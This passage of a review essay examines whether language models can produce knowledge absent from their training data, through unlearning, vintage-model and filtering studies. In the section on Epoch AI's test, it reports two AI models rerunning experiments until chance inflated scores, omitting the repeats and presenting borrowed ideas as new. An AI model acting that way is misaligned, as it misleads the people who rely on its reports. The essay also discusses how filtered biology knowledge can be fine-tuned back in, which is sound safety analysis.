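Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether examples seen once increase discovery by fine-tuning two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B, to predict the chemical formulas of materials. For each material, the model received the elements, some target properties, such as stability, and the positions of the atoms without their identities. In one training example, it had to predict the formula MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆ from iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus, antimony and 36 unlabelled positions.

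The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database. The test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 copy, and both models' original training data ended in mid-2024. The researchers built training sets of equal size in which the share of examples with a unique combination of elements ranged from 0% to 100%.

The models found more formulas when more of the training examples were unique. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the test formulas when no combination of elements was unique, 22.5% when half the examples were unique and 27.8% when all were. This supports the direction of the theory but not its numbers. At a once-seen share of zero, the ceiling would consist only of the error terms, yet the model still found about a fifth of the formulas. One reason is that the researchers counted repeated combinations of elements,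 not repeated formulas, so a training set with no unique combinations could still contain many formulas that occurred once.

Several further tests make the effect look real:

- It remained when every training set drew on the same 5,000 combinations of elements, so greater variety does not explain it.
- It remained at low, medium and high reasoning effort, although more reasoning increased the number of discoveries.
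- It disappeared when the researchers repeated the training data three or five times. Calibration then worsened most in the sets with the most unique examples, as the theory would lead one to expect.

The theory also predicts that discoveries and falsehoods increase together. They did for unseen materials from the 2024 database. But for the 2025 materials, 98–99% of the output was new at every setting, so falsehoods decreased as discoveries increased.

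The researchers gave the model a great deal of help, including which elements to use, so it only had to work out their proportions. When they withheld everything except the elements, its best score fell from 27.8% to 13.9%. When they instead added reasoning by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had seen the answer, the score rose to 97.3%. A formula that is new to a database may also have appeared in a paper years earlier. The test materials were, on average, harder for the original models to predict than the training materials, but a few of the formulas could still have been familiar.

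In a second experiment, the models had to find a single edit to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would change its activity by given amounts in three types of human cell. There are 600 possible substitutions, and insertions add more, so 16 blind guesses would succeed less than 3% of the time. The data came out in October 2024, after both models' training data ended. Here a training sequence counted as unique if no other overlapped with it by more than 150 letters. Both models again found the edit more often as the share of unique sequences rose, whether they had one attempt or 16. But models trained only on DNA edits did much worse on materials, and the share of unique sequences made no difference to those results.

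### Reinventing algorithms after unlearning

No one had deliberately removed the answers in the earlier experiments. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove known ideas from models and see whether the models could find them again. They chose 20 famous algorithms (step-by-step procedures for solving a type of problem). Training a model from scratch without one of these would have cost too much, so they used unlearning on three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights. For each algorithm, this meant rewarding a model for readable answers that revealed nothing about it. Afterwards, an average of 90–96% of the models' answers to test questions revealed nothing.

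The researchers then gave the model a programming task that the algorithm solves and told it how efficient the solution had to be. The model could run code, and a submission counted only if it passed every test within a time limit. The model made 128 attempts at each of three hint levels, spread over eight versions of the task. It received either no hint, a general hint about the approach, or a full description of the steps in ordinary language. These are the percentages of successful attempts by Google's Gemma 4 12B, the strongest of the three:

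| Algorithm | What it does | No hint | General hint | Full steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Finds the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Dijkstra | Finds the shortest routes from one point in a network | 88.3 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Bellman-Ford | Does the same when some links have negative lengths | 34.4 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Moore vote | Finds the item that fills more than half of a list | 0.0 | 3.1 | 87.5 |
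| Strassen | Multiplies grids of numbers with fewer multiplications | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 20 | | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, Gemma succeeded at least once with 11 of the 20 algorithms, and the two smaller models, both versions of Qwen3 4B, succeeded with ten and six. No model recovered the other nine. A Chinese programming site rated most of those as difficult, but one of them, the Moore vote, is very simple. It goes through a list once, keeping one candidate and a counter. Gemma could nearly always program the algorithm from a description of its steps, so it failed because it lacked the idea.

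When a submission failed, the same model acted as a verifier and wrote a diagnosis for the next round. Without these diagnoses, the models wrote less and less in later rounds, and sometimes gave up or blamed the testing software. For the Qwen model that reasons before answering, its own diagnoses raised the average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, and diagnoses from a stronger model raised it to 36.6%. The number of algorithms it recovered stayed at ten in all three cases, so feedback only helped the model find solutions it could already reach.

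The main objection to the experiment is that unlearning may hide knowledge without removing it. The researchers used questions about each algorithm to train the models to stop discussing it, and deliberately kept programming tasks out of that training. A model could therefore have lost the ability to explain Kadane's algorithm but kept the ability to write it. The reasoning Qwen model revealed nothing about that algorithm in any test answer, yet solved the task in 96.1% of attempts. It may have reinvented the algorithm or used knowledge that unlearning had only hidden.

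The failures are also ambiguous, because an unlearned model that avoids an algorithm's name may still know the algorithm but fail to retrieve it. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues left the weights of four reasoning models, and therefore their knowledge, unchanged and only blocked them from writing the algorithms' names. Success rates fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points. The names evidently help models retrieve the procedures, much as the list of Nepal's kings helped Gemini recall the tenth.

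Unlearning can also damage other abilities. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to an average of 68.0% after unlearning. The score fell to 45.6% when Gemma unlearned the inverse Burrows-Wheeler transform, a procedure used in file compression, which it then failed to reinvent without hints. The reasoning Qwen model's score fell less, from 81.3% to an average of 77.1%, but it also failed on all nine algorithms, so damage can't fully explain the failures.

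Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as a rough upper bound on what a model could invent without prior knowledge, because some knowledge probably survived unlearning. The bound holds only if unlearning didn't harm the model in other ways. They also conclude that current models have limited ability to invent foundational algorithms, but this goes beyond the evidence because the largest model they applied unlearning to had 12 billion weights.

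### Removing what implies a result

A model can rebuild a missing result if it still has very closely related knowledge. *Unlearning as Ablation*, a position paper from 2025, proposes a stricter test. Researchers would remove the result together with its "forget-closure" (the lemmas that support it, its paraphrases and the combinations of facts that imply it). The model would then have to derive the result from a permitted set of axioms and tools. The paper outlines a small trial in mathematics and algorithms but reports no experiments.

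Deleting either of the two pages about the Bergen concert stops a model from combining them to work out the title of Hedda Brunvoll's symphony. But a programme for the concert, a review and a letter from the conductor might each provide another way to work it out, and a researcher would have to find them all.

Mathematics poses a harder problem because the axioms imply every theorem, so removing everything that implies a theorem would leave nothing to derive it from. The test therefore depends on which results researchers delete as supporting lemmas and which they keep as starting points. A model may need only one obvious step to restore a theorem if nothing else is deleted, but deleting a century of preparatory work as well would require the model to do much more than the original discoverer did.

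The algorithm experiment shows how hard it is to judge what counts as close, because related knowledge doesn't help if the model fails to recognise that it applies. Prim's algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and its structure is very similar to that of Dijkstra's. Zhao and colleagues unlearned one algorithm at a time, so a model without Prim's should still have had Dijkstra's to adapt. But without hints, Gemma found Prim's algorithm in only 3.1% of attempts, and neither Qwen model found it at all.

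### A training method from after the cutoff

Researchers can avoid the problems of unlearning by choosing an idea that appeared after a model's training data ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The idea was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and no internet access.

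Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, and counting only the legitimate part of the method, it achieved 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol knew about. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models nevertheless reported success. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and the records of their work show they recognized that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the repeats. Both write-ups also presented ineffective or borrowed mechanisms as new.

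The failure doesn't show that the models lacked the idea, because models that probably knew it also fell short. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing its analysis, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Neither fully matched the original. A model that thought of SDPO on its own might therefore still have failed, because it also had to make the method work. The test has covered only one method so far, and it would have given credit for a different invention that performed equally well.

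### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

A vintage model learns only from text published before a chosen year, so it should contain nothing discovered later. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to pretend it is living in the past does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one of the largest vintage models, talkie, which has 13 billion weights. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. To see how far it could go beyond its training, they gave talkie and smaller vintage models programming problems in Python, a language created decades after the models' cutoff. The prompt included a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem.

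The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern models of the same design, though larger vintage models did better than smaller ones. Every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the original and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the answer required only a very small change to code already in the context, so it provides little evidence about whether models can combine facts stored in their weights.

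Talkie can also state facts from after the period its training text was meant to cover. An earlier version with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training text through a modern document with the wrong date or a later editor's introduction to an old book. Software that reads scanned pages can also add them. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI-based systems sometimes insert present-day facts into historical text, so they used older software, which makes more ordinary errors.

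Leaks matter more for a test of discovery than for most uses of these models. A tester who didn't know about this leak might credit talkie with predicting the New Deal. Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Surprise increased for events after the cutoff, most of all for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. If surprise is lower for the 1930s than for the 1950s, the cause could be foresight, leaked text or language closer to that of talkie's training data.

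Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from the scans. Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern knowledge, since developers often use answers from modern chatbots. Luo and colleagues instead built the answers from historical passages, and each answer could use only words from its passage and a short list of grammatical words. They still don't claim to have removed every leak.

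### Model size and missing text

When a vintage model fails to make a discovery, the model may be too small, its training text may be too poor, or the discovery may have been impossible to work out from what people knew at the time. Luo and colleagues compared several models, which helps to separate these explanations. The scores below are percentages on multiple-choice tests where guessing would earn about 25%. The two ARC tests contain school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.

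| Model | Training text | Weights (billions) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

The larger vintage models did better, but they also had later cutoffs and different sources. Size can't explain why GPT-2 XL, with about a fifth of TypewriterLM's weights, clearly beat it on two tests and roughly matched it on the third. That difference must come largely from the training text and how well it suits modern test questions.

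For a more controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computation as talkie. The two models did about equally well on language and arithmetic. The modern model did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut its lead roughly in half. The researchers suspect that bad scans and a different mix of subjects account for much of the rest. In separate experiments, models trained on ordinary machine-read scans learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

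The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The theory was derivable only in the weaker sense. Physicists already had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, but these did not determine a single theory. A tester could still check a proposed theory against the measured drift.

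This test would not be fair for any of the three vintage models in the table. Talkie's training text includes writing from after Einstein published the theory. GPT-1900's training text stops before special relativity, so a tester would have to put the later evidence in the prompt. The model is unlikely to make use of that evidence, because it does no better than guessing on the harder school science questions. TypewriterLM's cutoff is closer to the right date, but its training text comes mostly from the nineteenth century, and the Royal Society's scientific papers make up only 0.13% of it. The text is also in English, but Einstein and many of the physicists he drew on published in German. The model therefore lacks premises that were available in 1911, as well as the theory.

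A failure would be more informative if the model could first reproduce difficult derivations that its training text does contain. A larger model would also help. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest models of this kind.

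### Mathematical results that nobody had written down

The strongest evidence that models can produce facts missing from their training data comes from open problems, which need no filtering because nobody knew the answers. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite this as one of several such results. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In September, OpenAI published a construction in which a solution to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, breaks down in finite time.

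The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map of the same type reverses the first one. Confirming a counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. Although a counterexample would have been easy to recognize, nobody had generated one in 87 years.

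These results are consistent with the theoretical limits on discovery. Those limits apply to how well a model can guess frontier statements, which its evidence leaves open. A mathematical theorem follows from axioms that appear in countless documents, so in principle the text already settles it, even if nobody has worked out the proof. We can therefore infer little from the limits about how many such consequences a model can derive with enough reasoning.

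Fable 5 contributed to the Jacobian result but could not improve on an existing training method in Epoch AI's test. One likely reason is that a proposed counterexample can be checked faster and more reliably than a training method. A computer can test a counterexample by exact algebra, and a wrong candidate fails every time. Testing a training method takes hours of computing, and the score varies by chance from run to run, which led both models to report improvements that weren't real.

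Epoch AI also chose its target in advance and reported the failure, whereas mathematicians can try models on hundreds of open problems and publish the successes, so readers can't tell from a list of solved problems how often the models fail. People also took part in the work, and another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the Jacobian problem. Both points make it hard to estimate how likely a model is to find a particular missing fact chosen by somebody else, although the new results were still absent from the training text.

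Success in mathematics also does not extend to arbitrary facts, which reasoning cannot supply. A missing laboratory procedure falls between a theorem and an arbitrary fact, because known chemistry may narrow the possibilities a great deal, but someone still has to run an experiment to find out which works.

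## What do models trained on filtered data still know?

Filtering a subject out of the training text leaves a model knowing much less about it, but how much the model still seems to know depends on the test. One filtered model did clearly better than chance when it chose from four answers, but no better than chance when researchers compared the probability it gave each answer separately. The unlearned models that tried to reinvent famous algorithms had read about them in training. A filtered model has never read most of the text on the removed subject, so its correct answers are less likely to come from hidden knowledge.

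### Filtering half a trillion tokens

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They tested this with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous facts.

The filter first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training set. The rest go to a small classifier, which keeps or removes each one. Filtering the whole dataset added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

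The researchers also tried a stronger filter that skips the classifier and deletes every document the list catches. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training, or about 35 million. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of those on the target subject, but more than half of the documents it caught were about something else. The weak filter in the table used the list alone for the main stage and added the classifier for the final 50 billion tokens, which included many scientific papers.

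| Test (guessing scores 25%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Questions that models can answer without reading them | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The remaining questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio as a completion test | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The filters lowered scores on the target subject by 12 or 13 points overall and hardly affected general knowledge. They may also have deleted examples of multiple-choice questions, but lack of practice with that format doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model nearly 99,000 extra documents of multiple-choice practice, both gained about two points on the harder target questions.

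The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the target subject. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by methods applied after training, whose protections usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those methods but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

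The filtered models could still use the missing information when given it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in their context.

### What a 33% reduction means

Anthropic researchers reported a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reduced performance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%. The test consisted of WMDP questions, and accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The 33% comes from comparing the two scores after subtracting the 25% that guessing would earn:

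(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 67%

The filtered model kept 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing and lost the other 33%.

Subtracting chance accuracy makes sense because no filter should push a model below it. If a model either knows an answer or guesses among four options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, where k is the share of answers it knows. On that assumption, the unfiltered model knew 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one knew 7.7%. Both figures are low, so the experiment mainly shows that a filter can remove some of what little a weak model knows. By the same calculation, the strong filter used by O'Brien and colleagues removed 46% of the model's advantage over guessing on the full WMDP-Bio test.

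Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on general knowledge, prose or code. The 33% comes from one setting of their classifier's rejection threshold, which determined how much data they deleted. They tested harmful knowledge only with multiple-choice questions.

### Hiding words and not training on them

Filters that delete whole documents miss scattered phrases on the unwanted subject and throw away harmless text. Rathi and Radford measured both problems using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their training set of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents their classifier flagged as medical, about half of the tokens were not medical. A model can learn a lot from scattered phrases. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from short quotations in English pages.

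The researchers therefore compared document filtering with two ways of filtering individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine. When the methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

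To express the damage in terms of computing, they estimated how much training an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same result

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold when the researchers hid medical tokens. When developers increase training text in proportion to model size, compute grows roughly with the square of the size. A 1.8-billion-parameter model with a 30-fold slowdown therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million. No model in the main series is that small, so the 7,000 figure may be an extrapolation.

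Both slowdowns grew with model size, because extra compute improved predictions of medical text less in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very large models can learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

The two kinds of token filtering differ in the text the model receives as input. Suppose a filter targets the title in the sentence "The orchestra played *Winter Ferries*, and the audience laughed at the ship's horn."

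- With loss masking, the title stays in the text, but training ignores how well the model predicts it. The model never practises writing "Winter Ferries" after "played". It does practise predicting "ship's horn", and reading the title helps with that. The penalty for a bad prediction of "horn" also adjusts the weights that process the title, so the model can learn something about what the title means.
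- With removal, a placeholder replaces each word of the title, and training ignores the placeholders as well. The model can learn neither to write the title nor to read it.

Loss masking comes close to creating a model that can read about a concept but has no practice writing about it. If the conjecture about separate reading and writing features is right, such a model should recognize facts it can't generate.

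The results only partly fit the conjecture. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers, the model trained with removal needed about four times as many tokens as the one trained with loss masking to catch up with an unfiltered model. Reading medical words had evidently taught the masked model something useful. But all the filtered models scored around chance on two multiple-choice medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, so the masked model had not learned to recognize the right answers from the medical text it read. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the exams are hard for models of this size and many questions require more than recognizing a single fact.

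The models also answered open questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of common medical searches, and another language model marked the replies. In one place the paper reports that token filtering reduced correctness tenfold, and in another up to twentyfold. Document filtering reduced it less. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model replied that a cold occurs when the temperature is below 40°F and Covid when it is below 70°F. It then listed coughing as a symptom of a cold, so it had kept some relevant knowledge. The model trained with removal described both as a lack of heat.

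### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

A developer may want a filtered model to decline questions on the missing subject instead of making up answers. This might be hard to teach, since the model has to identify a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

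The model trained with removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but ordinary questions barely more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the rule badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Recognizing a subject evidently requires far less than recognizing facts about it. A simple probe of the network's activity separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. But in the smallest token-filtered models, a probe had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models learn to separate words they were trained on from words they weren't. That distinction is enough for refusing questions about a whole subject, but a developer who wanted the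 model to answer some medical questions and refuse others would need a more precise one.

### Mislabelled text

All these methods depend on labels that mark which text is on the unwanted subject, and the labels are never perfect. Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier can score well on a test and still filter badly. Their best classifier on artificial test documents was a large model given written instructions. When they added it as a second check on their usual filter, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

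Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, proposed a method that tolerates such errors better. Instead of deleting unwanted text, they let the model learn from it but confine what it learns to a small set of weights, which they erase after training. The method, called SGTM, treats text in three ways:

1. If a label marks a document as unwanted, the document can change only the dedicated weights.
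2. If a label marks it as harmless, the software switches the dedicated weights off while the model reads it, so the other weights learn to work without them.
3. If a document has no reliable label, it can change all the weights.

An unwanted document that escapes labelling falls into the third group, so training on it could change any of the network's weights. In practice, it mostly changes the dedicated weights, because they already contain what the model has learned about the subject and respond most strongly to it.

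The researchers measured how much escapes by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then erasing the Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the erasure, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns as much from a document the filter misses as from any other. With SGTM, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

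In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with a filter that deleted only biology articles and a stricter one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The SGTM model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. It kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the model trained with the strict filter, but less than the one trained with the weaker filter. SGTM also slowed general learning by about 5–6%.

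A model trained this way did read the unwanted facts, unlike a model trained on strictly filtered data, but it relearned them about as slowly. Restoring the original predictions took 92 million tokens of biology text after either SGTM or strict filtering, compared with 13 million after an unlearning method called RMU.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, giving each subject its own module that a developer can switch on or off. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, they found that one such model could approximate several models trained on separately filtered data. Anthropic, which took part in the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

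### What a multiple-choice score can hide

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, more than their filtered models scored. To look for other shortcuts, they gave three larger models the four options without the question. These models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three chose the correct option for the same 405 questions. They removed those questions and used the remaining 868 as a stricter test.

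This did not remove every shortcut. The published totals imply that the three models still answered 27%, 29% and 34% of the 868 questions correctly from the options alone. The filtered models scored about 34–35% on the same set when they could also see the questions. Shortcuts could therefore explain much of the filtered models' advantage over guessing, though a smaller model may be worse at finding them.

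Some shortcuts also require knowledge of the subject. For example, only one of the four options may be a true statement, regardless of the question. This would help explain why filtering also lowered scores on the 405 shortcut questions.

A failed experiment provides stronger evidence that the scores measure more than factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data to reduce their filtered models' knowledge further, but scores on the target subject often rose. False statements should not teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the answer options.

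The completion test removes the help a model gets from seeing the four options together. The software measures how well the model predicts each answer after the question and picks the one with the lowest perplexity. The test leaves out questions that make sense only with all the options in view. It is still a test of recognition, because the tester supplies the right answer among the options.

The model trained with the strong filter kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the stricter multiple-choice test, but none on the completion test. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random, its completion score of 24.4% on 1,076 questions suggests that it knew at most about 3% of the answers, while the unfiltered model would have known about 15%.

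However, the completion test is also worse at detecting knowledge. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored nine points higher than the unfiltered model on the stricter multiple-choice questions, but almost exactly the same on the completion test. A model could therefore know something that only the multiple-choice test detects. A filtered model's extra points on the multiple-choice test could come from shortcuts, from facts in documents that the filter missed, or from inferences based on the remaining biology. Giving the filtered models the answer options without the questions would help to identify shortcuts, but O'Brien and colleagues ran that check only on the three larger models.

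Rathi and Radford's results for medicine were more consistent. Their filtered models scored around chance in both multiple-choice and completion form, and their open answers were also poor. Together, these results are better evidence of missing knowledge than the open answers alone, because knowledge too weak for an open question is often enough to choose from four options. A model that can't beat guessing even when given the options probably has much less knowledge to recover.

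A model that scores at chance on one kind of recognition test may still know the fact. In the reversal-curse experiments, models could often produce a name that they failed to choose from four options. A filtered model's low score is also hard to interpret unless the unfiltered model does well on the same test. Rathi and Radford therefore gave medical exams only to their largest models, after finding that smaller unfiltered ones were too weak for a useful comparison.

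### Predicting a text and knowing its facts

Studies of small models often use loss instead, which is the model's average error in predicting text on the removed subject. Loss can detect changes too small to affect exam scores, but it also depends on the text's style and vocabulary. This may explain why findings seem to conflict on how quickly filtered models relearn.

Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) removed the most medical fifth of their training text. A billion-parameter model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. Shilov and colleagues' model, trained with the weaker of the two Wikipedia filters, needed 85 million tokens of biology text, about 850 times as many.

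Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by adapting to the language of research papers. The unfiltered Wikipedia model, by contrast, had already been trained on about 137 million tokens of biology articles like those in the test, so matching it probably required learning many more of the facts.

A high loss doesn't always mean that a model knows less. Glarou and Jaggi also trained models that periodically took a step to make medical text less probable. At a billion parameters, such a model needed 20 times as many tokens to catch up as one trained with filtering alone. But this training can make a right answer less probable than it would be in a model that simply lacked the knowledge. RMU has a similar effect on loss, but models treated with it recover quickly.

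### Answers without reasoning

No filtered model in these experiments reasoned at length before answering. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and took answers from their output probabilities. Chen and colleagues scored each model's first choice on multiple-choice questions. Rathi and Radford's chat models could write several sentences but had not been trained to reason. The other studies of small models relied on loss.

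The tests could therefore have missed some stored facts. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking often recovers facts that a model can't state directly. If a filter misses a few documents, a model might store their facts too weakly to use in a quick answer. Multiple-choice questions would reveal some of these facts, but probably not all.

The tests also give little evidence about whether a model could work out the removed facts from the science that the filter left in. In O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, the filtered models could use relevant information from a supplied passage, but the passage contained the answer, so the models did not have to recall related facts from their weights and combine them. The models in these exam-based tests had at most 6.9 billion weights and no training in reasoning, so they would probably have been bad at this even with more time. Their failure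 would therefore not tell us much about a larger model trained to reason. Rathi and Radford expect that advanced filtered models would need to reason at considerable length about tasks in the missing subject.

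## How durable is a filtered gap in knowledge?

Anyone who has the missing text can easily close the gap a filter leaves by putting the text in the model's context or training the model on it. Without that text, the gap closes only if the filter missed something or the model works out the missing facts from what remains, and there is much less evidence that either happens. In experiments so far, filtering has worked better on larger models, although greater general ability should make the gap easier to close in all of these ways.

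### Text that the filter missed

Filtering almost always misses some text on the subject. The word list that O'Brien and colleagues used caught 98% of relevant documents. At that rate, a training set with a million relevant documents would keep 20,000 of them, and one with ten million would keep 200,000. The remaining text can close the gap only if it contains the facts that matter and the model can learn them from very few mentions. The published experiments use models with at most a few billion parameters, so they don't show how well the largest models would learn from so few mentions.

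A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more. Rathi and Radford found that an aggressive filter works well if the model is large enough. The filter removes nearly all text on the target subject but leaves some on neighbouring subjects, and a large model can learn those subjects from fewer examples. The resulting model is somewhat worse in general. Rathi and Radford also labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a developer training a leading model has no more capable model to use. Their classifiers looked for text about medicine, but text on other subjects may also improve a model's medical ability.

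A test can miss the same text that the filter misses. Glarou and Jaggi used one classifier both to filter their training text and to choose some of their test text. If the classifier missed a type of medical writing, the model would learn from that writing and the test text chosen by the classifier would leave it out.

### Training the knowledge back in

To train the knowledge back in, an attacker needs the model's weights or a service that fine-tunes it, plus relevant text and computing time. Researchers have measured this method more thoroughly than any other way to close the gap, and it usually works.

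Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2 models, which learn from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. The filtered models became worse at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins and the effects of mutations, especially for viruses that infect humans, but largely kept their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed virus families restored the lost performance, and even for the largest models this cost only about $80 in time on an H100, a chip used to train AI. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute describes the safeguard as effective and selective but not necessarily durable.

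The $80 covers only computing. The attacker must already have the removed sequences, which are easy to find in public databases. A scattered or secret procedure would be much harder to collect, and someone who had collected it might no longer need the model.

Researchers often describe filtering as far more durable than unlearning. How much more depends on the filter, as these comparisons with RMU, the unlearning method, show:

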